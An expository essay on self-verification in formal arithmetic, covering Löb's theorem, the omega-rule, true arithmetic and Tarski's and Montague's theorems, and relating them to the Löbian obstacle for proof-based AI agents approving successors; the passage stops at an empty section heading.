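# Self-verification in non-computable theories: true arithmetic, the omega-rule and agents with oracles

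## What it takes for a theory, or an agent, to vouch for itself

Formal theories of arithmetic describe whole numbers, but they can also describe their own proofs if those proofs are coded as numbers. A sentence about numbers can then express that a theory never proves 0 = 1, or that if the theory proves some sentence A, then A holds. A theory verifies itself when it proves sentences of this kind about its own proofs. Two theorems limit this kind of self-verification. Kurt Gödel announced in 1931 that no consistent theory proves its own consistency if it contains enough arithmetic and a program can list its theorems. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that such a theory proves "if A is provable, then A" only if it proves A.

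In 2013, AI safety researchers asked whether an agent that acts only on proofs could ever approve building a successor that reasons just as it does. In the most direct formulation of the problem, Löb's theorem rules this out. The researchers called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

Both theorems assume that a program can list what the theory proves. Many theories don't meet this condition, including the set of all true sentences of arithmetic and theories with an unrestricted rule of inference that takes infinitely many premises. An agent with an oracle, an imagined device that answers questions no program can settle, could reason in such theories. No computer can run such an agent, but studying one helps to separate the part of the obstacle that comes from computation from the part that comes from self-reference.

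### Theories, proofs and codes

A theory is a set of sentences, in a formal language, that contains all its logical consequences. Logicians usually specify a theory by its axioms. A proof is then a finite list of formulas in which each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule, such as the one that derives B from A and "if A then B". The theorems are the sentences that have proofs.

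The standard example is Peano arithmetic, or PA. It has axioms for zero, successor, addition and multiplication, along with induction, the principle that if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. Induction is an infinite family of axioms, one for each property that a formula can express, but a program can still check whether a given sentence belongs to the family.

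The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* stresses the distinction between deciding a set and listing it. A program that decides a set gives a yes or no for every candidate. If a program only lists the members, a candidate that has not appeared yet may turn up later or never. A program can decide the axioms of PA, but it can only list the theorems, by generating all possible proofs.

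A theory is enumerable if some program lists its theorems. It is definable, a weaker condition, if some formula of arithmetic picks out its axioms, whether or not any program can find them. For example, suppose we add to PA, for each program that runs forever, an axiom stating that it runs forever. A formula picks out these axioms, so the new theory is definable. But it is not enumerable. PA already proves of every halting program that it halts, so a program that listed the new theory's theorems could be used to decide, for every program, whether it halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

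The quantifiers in a definition, the phrases "there is" and "for all", determine how far it lies beyond the reach of programs. Logicians count how often the two kinds alternate, and ignore a quantifier with a stated bound ("for all x below n"), since a finite search settles it. A Σ1 formula begins with "there is". For example, "program p halts" means that there is a number of steps after which p stops. "Program p never halts" is Π1, since it begins with "for all". One more alternation gives Σ2, as in "there is a time after which p prints nothing more", and Π2, as in "for every input there is a time by which p halts". Σn and Πn continue this pattern, and Δn contains what can be written in both forms. "x is prime" is Δ1. A set is enumerable by a program exactly when a Σ1 formula defines it, and decidable by one exactly when it is Δ1.

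Gödel assigned a number to every formula and to every finite list of formulas, so that operations on formulas, such as substituting a numeral for a variable, become calculations with numbers. "The list with code y is a proof in PA of the sentence with code x" is then a relation between two numbers. It is Δ1 because a program can check the list line by line. Putting "there is a y such that" in front gives the provability predicate, a Σ1 formula that is true of exactly the codes of PA's theorems. The consistency statement Con(PA) is the negation of this formula applied to the code of "0 = 1", so it is Π1.

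### Consistency, soundness and reflection

A theory T is consistent if it does not prove 0 = 1. A consistent theory can still prove many falsehoods. T is Σ1-sound if every Σ1 sentence it proves is true of the ordinary natural numbers, Σn-sound if the same holds for Σn sentences, and sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness implies Σn-soundness for every n, Σn-soundness implies Σ1-soundness, and Σ1-soundness implies consistency, because an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including false Σ1 sentences.

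All of these are properties that someone ascribes to T from outside. Ideally, T would express its own soundness in a single sentence meaning that every theorem of T is true. Arithmetic has no formula that defines truth for all its own sentences, so logicians instead use an infinite list, the reflection schema, which contains the sentence "if A is provable in T, then A" for each sentence A. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, characterises soundness by this schema and points out that consistency is in effect a special case. When A is "0 = 1", which is false, the corresponding sentence amounts to the claim that 0 = 1 is not provable in T, which is Con(T).

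If T is sound, then every sentence in its reflection schema is true. Which of them T proves is a separate matter.

### Löb's theorem

Write □A for the arithmetical sentence "A is provable in T". The standard argument rests on three facts about □, the derivability conditions:

- D1. If T proves A, then T proves □A.
- D2. T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- D3. T proves □A → □□A.

In words, for each of its theorems, T proves that it is a theorem. T also proves that its theorems are closed under the usual rule of inference, and that whatever is provable is provably so. David Hilbert and Paul Bernays used a more complicated set of conditions in 1939 to prove Gödel's theorem in full. Löb gave the simpler version, which he needed to answer a question Leon Henkin had asked in 1952; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* recounts the history. Gödel's sentence is equivalent to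 its own unprovability, and a consistent T does not prove it. Henkin asked whether T proves a sentence equivalent to its own provability. Löb showed that it always does, because whenever T proves □A → A, T also proves A.

The proof needs one more tool, the diagonal lemma. For any formula F(x) with one free variable there is a sentence S such that T proves "S if and only if F holds of the code of S". Apply it to the formula "if x is provable, then A". *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of lecture notes on computability, then takes twelve lines, each of them a theorem of T:

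1. S ↔ (□S → A), by the diagonal lemma
2. S → (□S → A), from line 1
3. □(S → (□S → A)), from line 2 by D1
4. □S → □(□S → A), from line 3 by D2
5. □S → (□□S → □A), from line 4 by D2
6. □S → □□S, by D3
7. □S → □A, from lines 5 and 6
8. □A → A, the hypothesis of the theorem
9. □S → A, from lines 7 and 8
10. S, from lines 1 and 9
11. □S, from line 10 by D1
12. A, from lines 9 and 11

The argument is a harmless version of Curry's paradox, in which the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists" seems to prove that Santa Claus exists. Replacing "true" with "provable" turns the paradox into a theorem, and the argument then proves A only in a theory that already contains line 8.

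Gödel's second theorem follows from Löb's theorem. Let A be "0 = 1", and suppose that T proves Con(T), that is, ¬□(0 = 1). Then T also proves □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, by propositional logic. By Löb's theorem, T proves 0 = 1. So a theory that meets the three conditions and proves its own consistency is inconsistent.

Gödel's theorem also shows that the grades of soundness differ. Since PA does not prove Con(PA), PA plus the negation of Con(PA) is consistent. But this theory proves the false Σ1 sentence "there is a number that codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA", so it is not Σ1-sound. To separate the higher grades, we can add all true Πn sentences to PA. No consistent extension of the resulting theory proves a false Σn sentence, because the negation of such a sentence is a true Πn sentence and therefore already an axiom. But some true Πn+1 sentence is still unprovable. Otherwise the Σn+1 formula "provable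 from PA and true Πn sentences" would define truth for Πn+1 sentences, which no Σn+1 formula can do. Adding the negation of the unprovable sentence gives a theory that is Σn-sound but not Σn+1-sound.

The reflection schema is stronger than the consistency statement in a similar way. Suppose PA + Con(PA) proved every sentence in the reflection schema for PA. One of these sentences is "if PA proves ¬Con(PA), then ¬Con(PA)". Together with the axiom Con(PA), it implies that PA does not prove ¬Con(PA), which means that PA + Con(PA) is consistent. PA + Con(PA) would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. So a theory needs more than a consistency statement to certify another theory's soundness.

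### Where enumerability enters

None of the twelve lines depends on a program being able to list the theorems of T. Line 1 requires T to be definable, so that a formula can express provability in T, and to contain enough arithmetic to handle substitution. The remaining lines use the hypothesis, the three conditions and propositional logic.

Enumerability is used earlier, in showing that a given theory meets the conditions. D1, for example, requires that T prove □A whenever it proves A. If T proves A, some number n codes the proof. When the axioms are decidable, checking that n codes a proof of A is a finite calculation. PA can reproduce any finite calculation, so if T contains PA, it proves □A. If no program can recognise the axioms, T may be unable to prove that the axioms used in its own proof are axioms. If T is enumerable, though, Craig's trick can replace such axioms with a decidable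 set that has the same theorems.

To prove D2, one joins a proof of A → B to a proof of A and adds B at the end. This works for any axioms.

D3 takes the most work to prove. *The Unprovability of Consistency* puts the full argument at about a dozen pages, since it amounts to carrying out the proof of D1 inside T. The usual proof first shows that, for every Σ1 sentence B, T proves "if B, then B is provable". When T is enumerable, □A ("A is provable in T") is itself a Σ1 sentence, so taking B to be □A gives D3. When the axioms of T need a definition that is Σ2 or higher in the arithmetical hierarchy, □A generally moves up the hierarchy too, and the result for Σ1 sentences no longer covers it.

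*Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (Saitou and Noguchi, 2026) confirms this division of labour by carrying out the whole development in Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step by computer. Its abstract version of Löb's theorem assumes only the three conditions and the diagonal lemma, with no restriction on the axioms. The concrete version uses the ordinary provability predicate and requires a Δ1 definition of the axioms to construct that predicate and verify the conditions. The proof of the second incompleteness theorem first passed Lean's checks in September 2024. Bailitis has separately checked Löb's theorem in two other proof assistants, Isabelle and Rocq.

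Outside arithmetic, too, the theorem depends on the conditions and not on computation. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) reads □ as "the agent knows" or "the agent believes". D1, D2 and D3 are then ordinary assumptions of epistemic logic under other names, and the standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once the language allows self-referential sentences. The derivation of this inconsistency does not assume that a program can list the theorems.

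The conditions are a poor definition of provability, though, and two examples show how much depends on the formula behind □. The formula "x is the code of a sentence" satisfies all three, but Gödel's theorem for this formula gives only the trivial result that a consistent theory does not prove that "0 = 1" fails to be a sentence. In the second example, due to J. Barkley Rosser, □A means "there is a proof of A, and no proof of not-A has a smaller code". For a consistent theory this formula is true of exactly the theorems, just like the ordinary one. But T proves that 0 = 1 is not provable in Rosser's sense, because it has a proof of 0 ≠ 1 and can check that none of the finitely many smaller codes belongs to a proof of 0 = 1. As Saitou and Noguchi note, T thereby proves Rosser's version of its own consistency statement. However, Rosser's formula must violate D2 or D3, so T cannot prove some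 of the most basic facts about provability in this sense. An agent that relied on this formula could therefore prove its own consistency in Rosser's sense, but could do little with the proof.

### An agent that builds its successor

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied these theorems to artificial agents in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. Their institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), released the draft in June 2013. The draft's abstract, which appears in MIRI's *New Research Page and Two New Articles* (2013), introduces "tiling" agents, whose decision systems approve the construction of very similar agents, so that the design repeats like a tile pattern.

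Suppose an agent A1 pursues a goal G and performs an action only after proving, in its theory T1, that the action achieves G. One of its options is to build a second agent, A0, which follows the same rule with a theory T0. A1 does not know which action A0 will choose, and there would be little point in building A0 if A1 had to work that out in advance. But A1 knows from A0's design that A0 follows the rule. A1 therefore reasons that if A0 performs an action b, then A0 has proved that b achieves G, and so b achieves G. It concludes that building A0 is safe.

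The difficulty lies in the word "therefore" in the second step. A0's proof that b achieves G shows only that T0 proves a certain sentence, but A1 needs to conclude that b actually achieves G. For that, A1 needs "if T0 proves that b achieves G, then b achieves G", which is an instance of the reflection schema for T0. Since A1 does not know which b will come up, it needs such an instance for every action that A0 might take. Knowing that T0 is consistent is not enough, because a consistent theory can prove that a disastrous action achieves G.

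Now let A0 reason in the same theory as A1, so that T0 and T1 are both T. By Löb's theorem, T proves "if T proves that b achieves G, then b achieves G" only if it proves that b achieves G. A1 could therefore approve A0 only after proving that each action open to A0 would achieve the goal. Adding the missing sentences to T as axioms does not remove the difficulty, because the enlarged theory must still meet the requirement for its own proofs. If it does so for every sentence, it proves every sentence, including 0 = 1, and licenses every action. A1 can vouch for a successor whose theory is suitably weaker than its own, but repeating this makes each successor's theory weaker than the last.

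Weaver describes the same failure in a simple setting. A machine M is allowed to perform some action once it has verified a sentence A. M builds an assistant that proves theorems in the same system, and the assistant reports a proof of A. M cannot act on the report, because it has learned only that A is provable, not that A is true. It has to fetch the proof and check it line by line, even though it already knows the check will succeed. The same problem arises without an assistant if M proves that a proof of A exists but that proof is too long for anyone to write down.

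Weaver grants that both cases can be handled by changing M's instructions so that a proof of "A is provable" licenses whatever a proof of A licenses, but he gives two more cases that this change does not handle. In the first, M proves "either A holds or A is provable". A ought to be safe to act on either way, but M has proved neither half. In the second, M needs a sentence of the form "for all n, A(n)" but can prove only that each of A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on is provable. No consistent enumerable theory that contains PA can always get from the second statement to the first. Let A(n) be "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1". The theory can prove that every instance is provable, because if n is not such a code, a finite check shows it, and if n is such a code, the theory is inconsistent and proves everything. But the general statement asserts the theory's own consistency, which the theory cannot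 prove.

How much this matters for AI depends on how agents make decisions. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff set up the obstacle for agents that must prove their actions good before taking them. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that it does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and they sketch tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. The argument still applies to agents that act on proofs, provided that their theory meets the three conditions.

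For an enumerable theory, the derivability conditions take little extra work to prove. An agent with an oracle could reason in a theory whose theorems no program can list. The usual proofs of D1 and D3 fail for such a theory, although the conditions might still hold. If the conditions depend on enumerability, can an agent whose theory is not enumerable vouch for itself?

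## The 1930s: the omega-rule, true arithmetic and what it cannot say

The obvious theory to try is true arithmetic, the set of all first-order sentences that are true of the natural numbers. No program can list it. For every sentence in the language of arithmetic, it contains either the sentence or its negation, whichever is true. But this definition doesn't specify what a proof of a sentence in the theory would look like. In the 1930s David Hilbert, Rudolf Carnap and Alfred Tarski each considered a rule of inference that would supply such proofs, though the proofs would be infinite.

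### Why anyone wanted an infinite rule

The omega-rule, named after ω, the symbol for the sequence of natural numbers, infers "for all x, A(x)" from the premises A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on, one for each number. An ordinary proof of a universal sentence gives a single argument that works for an arbitrary x. A consistent enumerable theory that contains PA can prove every instance separately and still not prove the universal sentence.

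Hilbert had hoped to prove the consistency of ordinary mathematics by "finitist" means, reasoning about concrete finite objects such as strings of symbols. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof Theory* (2018), he still believed in December 1930 that Wilhelm Ackermann and John von Neumann had done this for elementary arithmetic. He said so in a Hamburg lecture, published as *Die Grundlegung der elementaren Zahlenlehre* (1931), which also contains a new rule. Once finitist proofs have established every numerical instance of A(x), a mathematician may adopt "for all x, A(x)" as an axiom. The lecture required A(x) to be free of quantifiers, but Hilbert's last paper, also published in 1931 and written in response to Gödel's result, allowed formulas of any complexity.

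Carnap used the rule for a different purpose, to make every purely mathematical sentence either analytic, meaning that it follows from the rules of the language alone, or contradictory. Finite derivations cannot achieve this because, by Gödel's theorem, they leave some sentences undecided. In his 1934 book he therefore distinguished consequence from derivability. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Syntax of Language* explains, he defined consequence for his simpler formal language by adding the omega-rule to the finite rules, and called a sentence of that language analytic if it is a consequence of no premises. He credited the rule to Hilbert. Plisko's *Carnap rule*, an entry in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, credits Carnap instead, and some logicians still use that name.

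Tarski discussed the rule in a 1936 essay on what it means for one sentence to follow from others. He thought it certain that "every number has property P" follows, in the usual sense, from "0 has P", "1 has P" and so on, since the conclusion must be true if all the premises are. Yet some theories prove all the premises and not the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alfred Tarski* (2006) gives his reasons for not simply adding the omega-rule. Every accepted rule takes finitely many premises, while this one takes infinitely many. A finite substitute would let a theory infer the universal sentence after proving a coded statement that every instance is provable, but by Gödel's theorem the theory would remain incomplete no matter how many such rules one added. Tarski instead defined consequence through truth, so that a sentence follows from some premises if every interpretation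 that makes the premises true also makes it true. He also required this definition to count certain formal versions of the omega-rule as correct. John Etchemendy and others have claimed that it fails to, but Gómez-Torrente (1996), in *Tarski on Logical Consequence*, argues that it succeeds.

### Proofs as infinite trees

We can picture a proof that uses the omega-rule as a tree. The conclusion is at the root, the premises for each sentence are directly above it, and the tips are axioms. A sentence A that follows from B and "if B, then A" has two branches above it, while a sentence that follows by the omega-rule has infinitely many. Such a tree is an omega-proof if it is well-founded, which means that every path upward from the root reaches an axiom after finitely many steps.

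Without that last condition, anything would be provable. For example, a proof could have "0 = 1" at the root, with "0 = 1" and "if 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" above it as premises. The upper "0 = 1" could be derived in the same way, and so on forever. Each step follows a correct rule, but the path through the copies of "0 = 1" never reaches an axiom.

Well-foundedness also lets us prove that every omega-provable sentence has a given property. It is enough to show that every axiom has the property and that a rule's conclusion has it whenever all the premises do. If the sentence at the root of a proof then lacked the property, so would one of its premises, one of that premise's premises, and so on up an infinite path that never reached an axiom. A well-founded tree has no infinite path, so the root must have the property.

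Each path is finite, but there may be no finite bound on the lengths of all the paths. For example, suppose we have proofs of F(0) and of "for all x, if F(x), then F(x + 1)". A proof of F(1) needs a few more steps, a proof of F(2) a few more again, and so on. The omega-rule combines these proofs into a proof of "for all x, F(x)", which is a tree with longer and longer branches. Logicians measure the height of such a tree with ordinals, which continue the counting numbers with ω, then ω + 1, and so on. The example also shows that a theory with the omega-rule can derive all the induction axioms, so it doesn't need to assume them.

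*Impredicative consistency and reflection* (Fernández-Duque, 2015) lists three ways to define "provable with the omega-rule": the sentence has a proof that is a well-founded tree; one builds up the theorems in stages indexed by ordinals, and the sentence appears at one of them; or the sentence belongs to the smallest set that contains the axioms and is closed under the rules. A strong enough theory can prove that these definitions agree, but a weak one may be unable to.

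### The rule yields exactly the truths

PA with the omega-rule proves a sentence if and only if the sentence is true of the natural numbers. The proof below is essentially the one in the logic blog post *The Completeness of PA with the ω-rule* (2011).

One direction is soundness. The axioms of PA are true, and the ordinary rules preserve truth. The omega-rule does too, because every natural number has a numeral, so if A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on are all true, then "for all x, A(x)" is true. By the argument about well-founded trees, every omega-provable sentence is therefore true.

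For the other direction, it is enough to show that for every sentence A, either A or its negation has an omega-proof. If A is true, its negation is false, and by soundness a false sentence has no omega-proof. The omega-proof must then be a proof of A. The argument is an induction on the number of logical symbols in A, with "there is" treated as an abbreviation for "not for all not":

- A is an equation such as 2 + 3 = 5 or 2 × 2 = 5. PA proves or refutes it by calculation.
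- A is "not B". By the induction hypothesis, B or "not B" has an omega-proof. In the first case so does "not not B", which is the negation of A. In the second case so does A itself.
- A is "B and C". If both parts have omega-proofs, so does A. Otherwise the negation of one part has an omega-proof, and the negation of A follows from it.
- A is "for all x, B(x)". Each instance B(n) has fewer logical symbols than A, so the hypothesis applies to it. If every instance has an omega-proof, join all these proofs with one use of the omega-rule to obtain A. If some B(n) has none, then "not B(n)" has one, and the negation of A follows by ordinary logic.

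The proof uses only two facts about PA, that its axioms are true and that it settles equations. Robinson arithmetic (Q), which is essentially PA without induction, has both properties. So Q with the omega-rule also yields true arithmetic.

This is not a method for finding out which sentences are true. When the sentence is "for all x, B(x)", the proof splits into cases according to whether all the infinitely many instances are provable, and in general no program can tell which case holds. The omega-proof of a true sentence does little more than spell out why the sentence is true, with a branch for each number at every "for all" and a calculation at the end of each branch. Later logicians asked how much can still be proved if the rule may be used only a limited number of times.

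### Proving Con(PA) in one step

For each number n, PA proves "n does not code a PA proof of 0 = 1", because a finite check of n confirms it. Applying the omega-rule once to these infinitely many proofs gives "for all x, x does not code a PA proof of 0 = 1", which is Con(PA). Weaver's theorem-proving machine could not take this step, because it could prove only that each instance was provable.

Someone who doubts that PA is consistent gains nothing from this derivation. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove every sentence, including all the premises, and the omega-rule would still yield Con(PA). Hilbert's condition that the premises have finitist proofs does not help much either. Nobody can carry out infinitely many checks, so a finitist would need a general argument that all of them succeed, which would already be a finitist proof that PA is consistent.

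Omega-proofs were later used to prove consistency in a less direct way. Gerhard Gentzen had proved PA consistent in the 1930s by an intricate method, and in 1950 Kurt Schütte studied an infinitary version of PA that made the idea clearer. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, one first unfolds a PA proof into an omega-proof of height ω + m, for some finite m. One then removes the cuts, which are steps that rely on an auxiliary sentence and drop it from the conclusion, as a mathematician does with a lemma. This makes the proof tree taller, but its height stays below the ordinal ε₀, the limit of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. A proof without cuts contains only parts of its conclusion and instances of those parts, so it cannot end in a contradiction. The argument needs an induction principle for ordinals up to ε₀, which PA cannot prove in full. Anyone who accepts that principle gains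 a reason to believe Con(PA), which the one-step derivation does not provide.

### What true arithmetic contains

The one-step derivation works for every consistent definable theory, not just PA, so true arithmetic contains a consistency statement for each one, whether or not a program can list the theory's theorems.

Showing this requires a formula for provability in such a theory. Salehi and Seraji (2016), in *Gödel–Rosser's Incompleteness Theorems for Non–Recursively Enumerable Theories*, construct one from any formula that defines the axioms of T. A proof uses only finitely many axioms, so T proves A exactly when pure logic proves "if Z, then A" for some conjunction Z of T's axioms. Checking a proof in pure logic is a finite calculation, so only recognising the axioms may be beyond what a program can do. If the formula defining the axioms is Σn+1 or Πn, the provability predicate is Σn+1.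 Con(T) is the negation of this predicate applied to an absurd sentence. If T is consistent, Con(T) is true and therefore belongs to true arithmetic.

Suppose that T is sound as well as consistent. Then the sentence "if A is provable in T, then A" is true for every A. If T does not prove A, the sentence is true because its "if" part is false. If T proves A, the sentence is true because T is sound and A is therefore true. True arithmetic thus contains the entire reflection schema of every sound definable theory. Such theories include PA, PA + Con(PA), PA with an added axiom for each program that runs forever, and PA with all true Πn sentences as axioms, for any n.

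This is the strongest case for calling true arithmetic self-verifying. In the problem of the agent A1 and its successor, an A1 that reasoned in true arithmetic would have "if T proves that b achieves G, then b achieves G" as a theorem for every action b, so it could approve a successor that reasons in any sound definable theory, however strong. But the successor's theory would be weaker than A1's.

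A theory is complete if it proves every sentence or its negation. PA has many complete, consistent extensions besides true arithmetic. For example, we can build one by starting from PA with the negation of Con(PA), going through all sentences in order, and adding each one that is consistent with the theory so far. The result proves that some number codes a PA proof of 0 = 1, but also proves, for each particular n, that n does not. A theory is ω-consistent if it never proves that some number has a property while refuting every numerical instance. True arithmetic is the only complete ω-consistent extension of Q. Salehi and Seraji generalise this known result by proving a version of it for each level Πn.

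The argument is by induction on the arithmetical hierarchy. Let T be a complete ω-consistent extension of Q. T correctly decides every sentence whose quantifiers are all bounded, since a finite calculation settles each one. Suppose T proves all true Πn sentences. Then it also proves all true Σn sentences, because each has a true instance at a lower level. Now take a true Πn+1 sentence "for all z, B(z)", where B(z) is Σn. T proves every instance B(0), B(1), B(2), .... If T did not prove the universal sentence, then by completeness it would prove "there is a z such that not B(z)", and so would be ω-inconsistent. T therefore proves every true arithmetical sentence and, since it is consistent, no false ones.

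### Tarski's theorem

True arithmetic contains all its own logical consequences, so a sentence is provable in true arithmetic exactly when it is true. A provability predicate for true arithmetic would therefore be a formula True(x) that holds of exactly the codes of true sentences. Tarski proved in his 1933 monograph on truth that a sufficiently expressive language has no such formula.

Suppose that some arithmetic formula True(x) holds of exactly the codes of true arithmetic sentences. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence L such that PA proves "L if and only if True does not hold of the code of L". PA is sound, so this equivalence is true. But by the definition of True, L is true if and only if True does hold of its code. This is a contradiction, so True(x) does not exist.

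The argument turns the liar paradox, "this sentence is not true", into a proof. It depends on the diagonal lemma. Gödel had proved only a special case of the lemma, and Carnap is often credited with the general form, which appears in his 1934 book. In his own version of the theorem, which did not mention truth in the natural numbers, Tarski required an adequate definition of truth to yield, for each sentence A, the equivalence "A is true if and only if A". For any proposed definition, the diagonal lemma produces a sentence for which the theory proves the negation of this equivalence.

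In *Theorems of Tarski's Undefinability and Gödel's Second Incompleteness*, Salehi (2019) proves a theorem that implies both Tarski's theorem and Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. Let T be a sound theory that contains PA and has a Σn definition, for some n above 0. Its provability predicate is then also Σn, so there is a Πn sentence γ equivalent to "T does not prove γ". If γ were false, T would prove γ, and T would not be sound. So γ is true, and T does not prove it. For n = 1, this is Gödel's theorem that a sound enumerable theory does not prove every true Π1 sentence. For arbitrary n, it shows that any sound theory definable in arithmetic leaves out some truth, so true arithmetic is not definable in arithmetic. Salehi describes Tarski's theorem as Gödel's theorem with oracles. An oracle for an arithmetical formula lets its user decide the set that the formula defines, but no such oracle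 is enough to decide arithmetical truth.

True arithmetic has no definable set of axioms either. If a formula defined such a set, Salehi and Seraji's construction would turn that formula into a definition of truth.

The proof of Löb's theorem begins by applying the diagonal lemma to "if x is provable, then A". No formula of arithmetic expresses "x is provable in true arithmetic", so the proof cannot begin for that theory. True arithmetic therefore escapes the Löbian obstacle, but only because the language of arithmetic cannot express the soundness of true arithmetic as a whole, which leaves no reflection schema in that language for the theory to prove.

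### Montague's argument

An agent might not need an exact definition of its own theory. It might manage with some formula K(x), perhaps read as "x is known" or "x is safe to rely on", that behaves well enough for the purpose. Richard Montague published an argument in 1963 that limits this option too. He was interested in treating necessity as a property of sentences, but the argument applies to any formula K for which a theory T meets two conditions:

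- T proves "if K(A), then A", for every sentence A.
- Whenever T proves A, T proves K(A).

Here K(A) means that K holds of the code of A. If T contains Q, these conditions make it inconsistent:

1. M ↔ ¬K(M), by the diagonal lemma
2. K(M) → M, by the condition that K(A) implies A
3. K(M) → ¬K(M), from lines 1 and 2
4. ¬K(M), from line 3
5. M, from lines 1 and 4
6. K(M), from line 5, because T proves K of each of its theorems

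Lines 4 and 6 contradict each other. T need only contain Q and all its own logical consequences. Its axioms need not be enumerable or even definable, and K need not express provability in T. So an agent that reasons in a consistent theory containing Q cannot have a formula K that meets both conditions, whatever oracle it consults.

Montague's argument shows that there is at least one A for which T does not prove "if □A, then A". Löb's theorem shows that this holds for every A that T does not prove, but it requires two conditions that Montague's argument does not need, D2 (theorems are provably closed under inference) and D3 (whatever is provable is provably provable).

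Either of Montague's conditions is easy to satisfy alone in true arithmetic. Let K(x) be "PA proves x". True arithmetic contains "if PA proves A, then A" for every A, but it contains Con(PA) and not the false sentence "PA proves Con(PA)". Alternatively, let K(x) be "x is the code of a sentence". K then holds of everything that true arithmetic proves, but it also holds of "0 = 1", so K(A) does not imply A.

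### Four meanings of "contains its own soundness"

The claim that true arithmetic contains its own soundness could mean only that true arithmetic is sound. This is correct by definition, but a theory can be sound without containing a sentence that expresses its soundness. PA, for example, is sound but cannot prove even its own consistency.

The claim could also mean that true arithmetic contains the reflection schema of every sound definable theory. This is true, and it is an advantage over PA, which does not contain its own reflection schema. But true arithmetic is not definable, so none of these schemas is about true arithmetic itself.

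A third reading restricts the claim to sentences of limited complexity. Tarski's theorem rules out a single formula that defines all arithmetical truths, but for each fixed k above 0, there is a Σk formula, called a partial truth predicate, that defines the true Σk sentences. For k = 1, the sentences have the form "there is a y such that B(y)", where a finite calculation settles each instance B(n). The formula holds of such a sentence if there is an n for which the calculation confirms B(n). For k = 2, the sentences have the form "there is a y such that for all z, B(y, z)", and the formula holds if there is an n such that, for every m, a calculation confirms B(n, m). Each further alternation of quantifiers in the sentences requires another in the formula.

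The partial truth predicate True_k holds of a Σk sentence's code exactly when the sentence belongs to true arithmetic, so it can serve as a provability predicate for the Σk part of the theory. The reflection schema then consists of "if True_k(A), then A" for each Σk sentence A. True arithmetic contains all of these sentences, but PA proves them all too, because unpacking the definition of True_k turns True_k(A) into A. Stated as a single sentence, "every Σk sentence in true arithmetic is true" becomes "for all x, if True_k(x), then True_k(x)", which is a truth of logic. Reflection for PA is different, even when A is as simple as "0 = 1", because it connects provability with truth, and for PA these are not the same.

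Finally, the claim could mean that true arithmetic contains reflection for all of itself, with one predicate that covers sentences of every complexity. This is the claim that fails. Any given sentence is covered by a partial truth predicate True_k if the level k is high enough. But k determines how many quantifiers the formula True_k has, and no formula of arithmetic can quantify over k in True_k. Full reflection therefore cannot be stated as a sentence of arithmetic, unlike Con(PA), which is a true sentence that PA cannot prove.

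How much an agent would lose depends on its goal. Suppose that, for some fixed k, "b achieves G" is a Σk sentence for every action b. An agent that reasons in true arithmetic could then describe its successor as one that performs b only if True_k holds of "b achieves G", and it could easily prove that every action of such a successor achieves G. But this description assumes that the successor is right, so the agent would still have to establish that the machine it is about to build fits the description.

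### Adding a truth predicate

No formula of arithmetic defines arithmetical truth, but we can add a new predicate Tr to the language and stipulate that it holds of exactly the codes of true arithmetical sentences. The set of all true sentences in this extended language contains "if Tr(A), then A" for every arithmetical sentence A, which is the reflection schema for true arithmetic. It also contains "for every arithmetical sentence, Tr holds of either the sentence or its negation, but not both", and a sentence stating that whenever Tr holds of B(0), B(1), B(2) and so on, it holds of "for all x, B(x)". This last sentence expresses that true arithmetic is closed under the omega-rule.

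The omega-rule also generates this larger theory if the axioms include all the basic facts about Tr. Fernández-Duque gives a theory information about a set of numbers this way, adding the axiom "k is in the set" for every member k and "k is not in the set" for every other number k. With such axioms for Tr, the completeness proof still works, because the axioms settle the new basic sentences and the steps for "not", "and" and "for all" do not change.

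But the extended theory has the same gap for sentences of its own language. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence S of the extended language that is equivalent to "Tr does not hold of the code of S". Because S contains Tr, it is not a sentence of arithmetic, so Tr does not hold of its code. S is therefore true, without paradox, and the extended theory contains S but not Tr(S). Tarski's proof also applies to the extended language, so no formula in it defines the set of its truths. A second truth predicate could define that set, but adding it would create a third language, whose truths no formula of that language defines.

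Adding variables for sets of numbers has a similar effect. A natural number can code a finite proof, but an omega-proof is an infinite tree, and describing one takes a set of numbers. Second-order arithmetic has variables for such sets, so "some well-founded tree proves A with the omega-rule" can be written as a formula. Arithmetical truth is therefore definable in second-order arithmetic, although truth for second-order arithmetic itself is not.

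Carnap and Tarski both met this gap in the 1930s. Carnap showed that his definition of consequence for the richer of his two languages required a more expressive language. Tarski concluded in 1933 that he could not define truth for a language with variables for individuals, classes of individuals, classes of those classes, and so on for every finite level. At the time, he allowed the language used to state the definition only these same finite levels. In a postscript to the 1935 German translation, he accepted transfinite levels, or set theory, and noted that truth for the earlier language could then be defined. He added that defining truth for a language still requires a language of higher order.

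## 1937 to 1962: limited uses of the omega-rule, ordinal logics and oracles

PA with the unrestricted omega-rule proves every arithmetical truth, but no formula of arithmetic expresses provability in the resulting theory. Limiting the rule makes such a formula possible again, so one can ask whether the theory proves its own consistency, a question J. Barkley Rosser answered in 1937. Over the next 25 years, Alan Turing, Joseph Shoenfield, Solomon Feferman and others looked for ways to reach the same arithmetical truths by steps a program can carry out.

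### Counting uses of the rule

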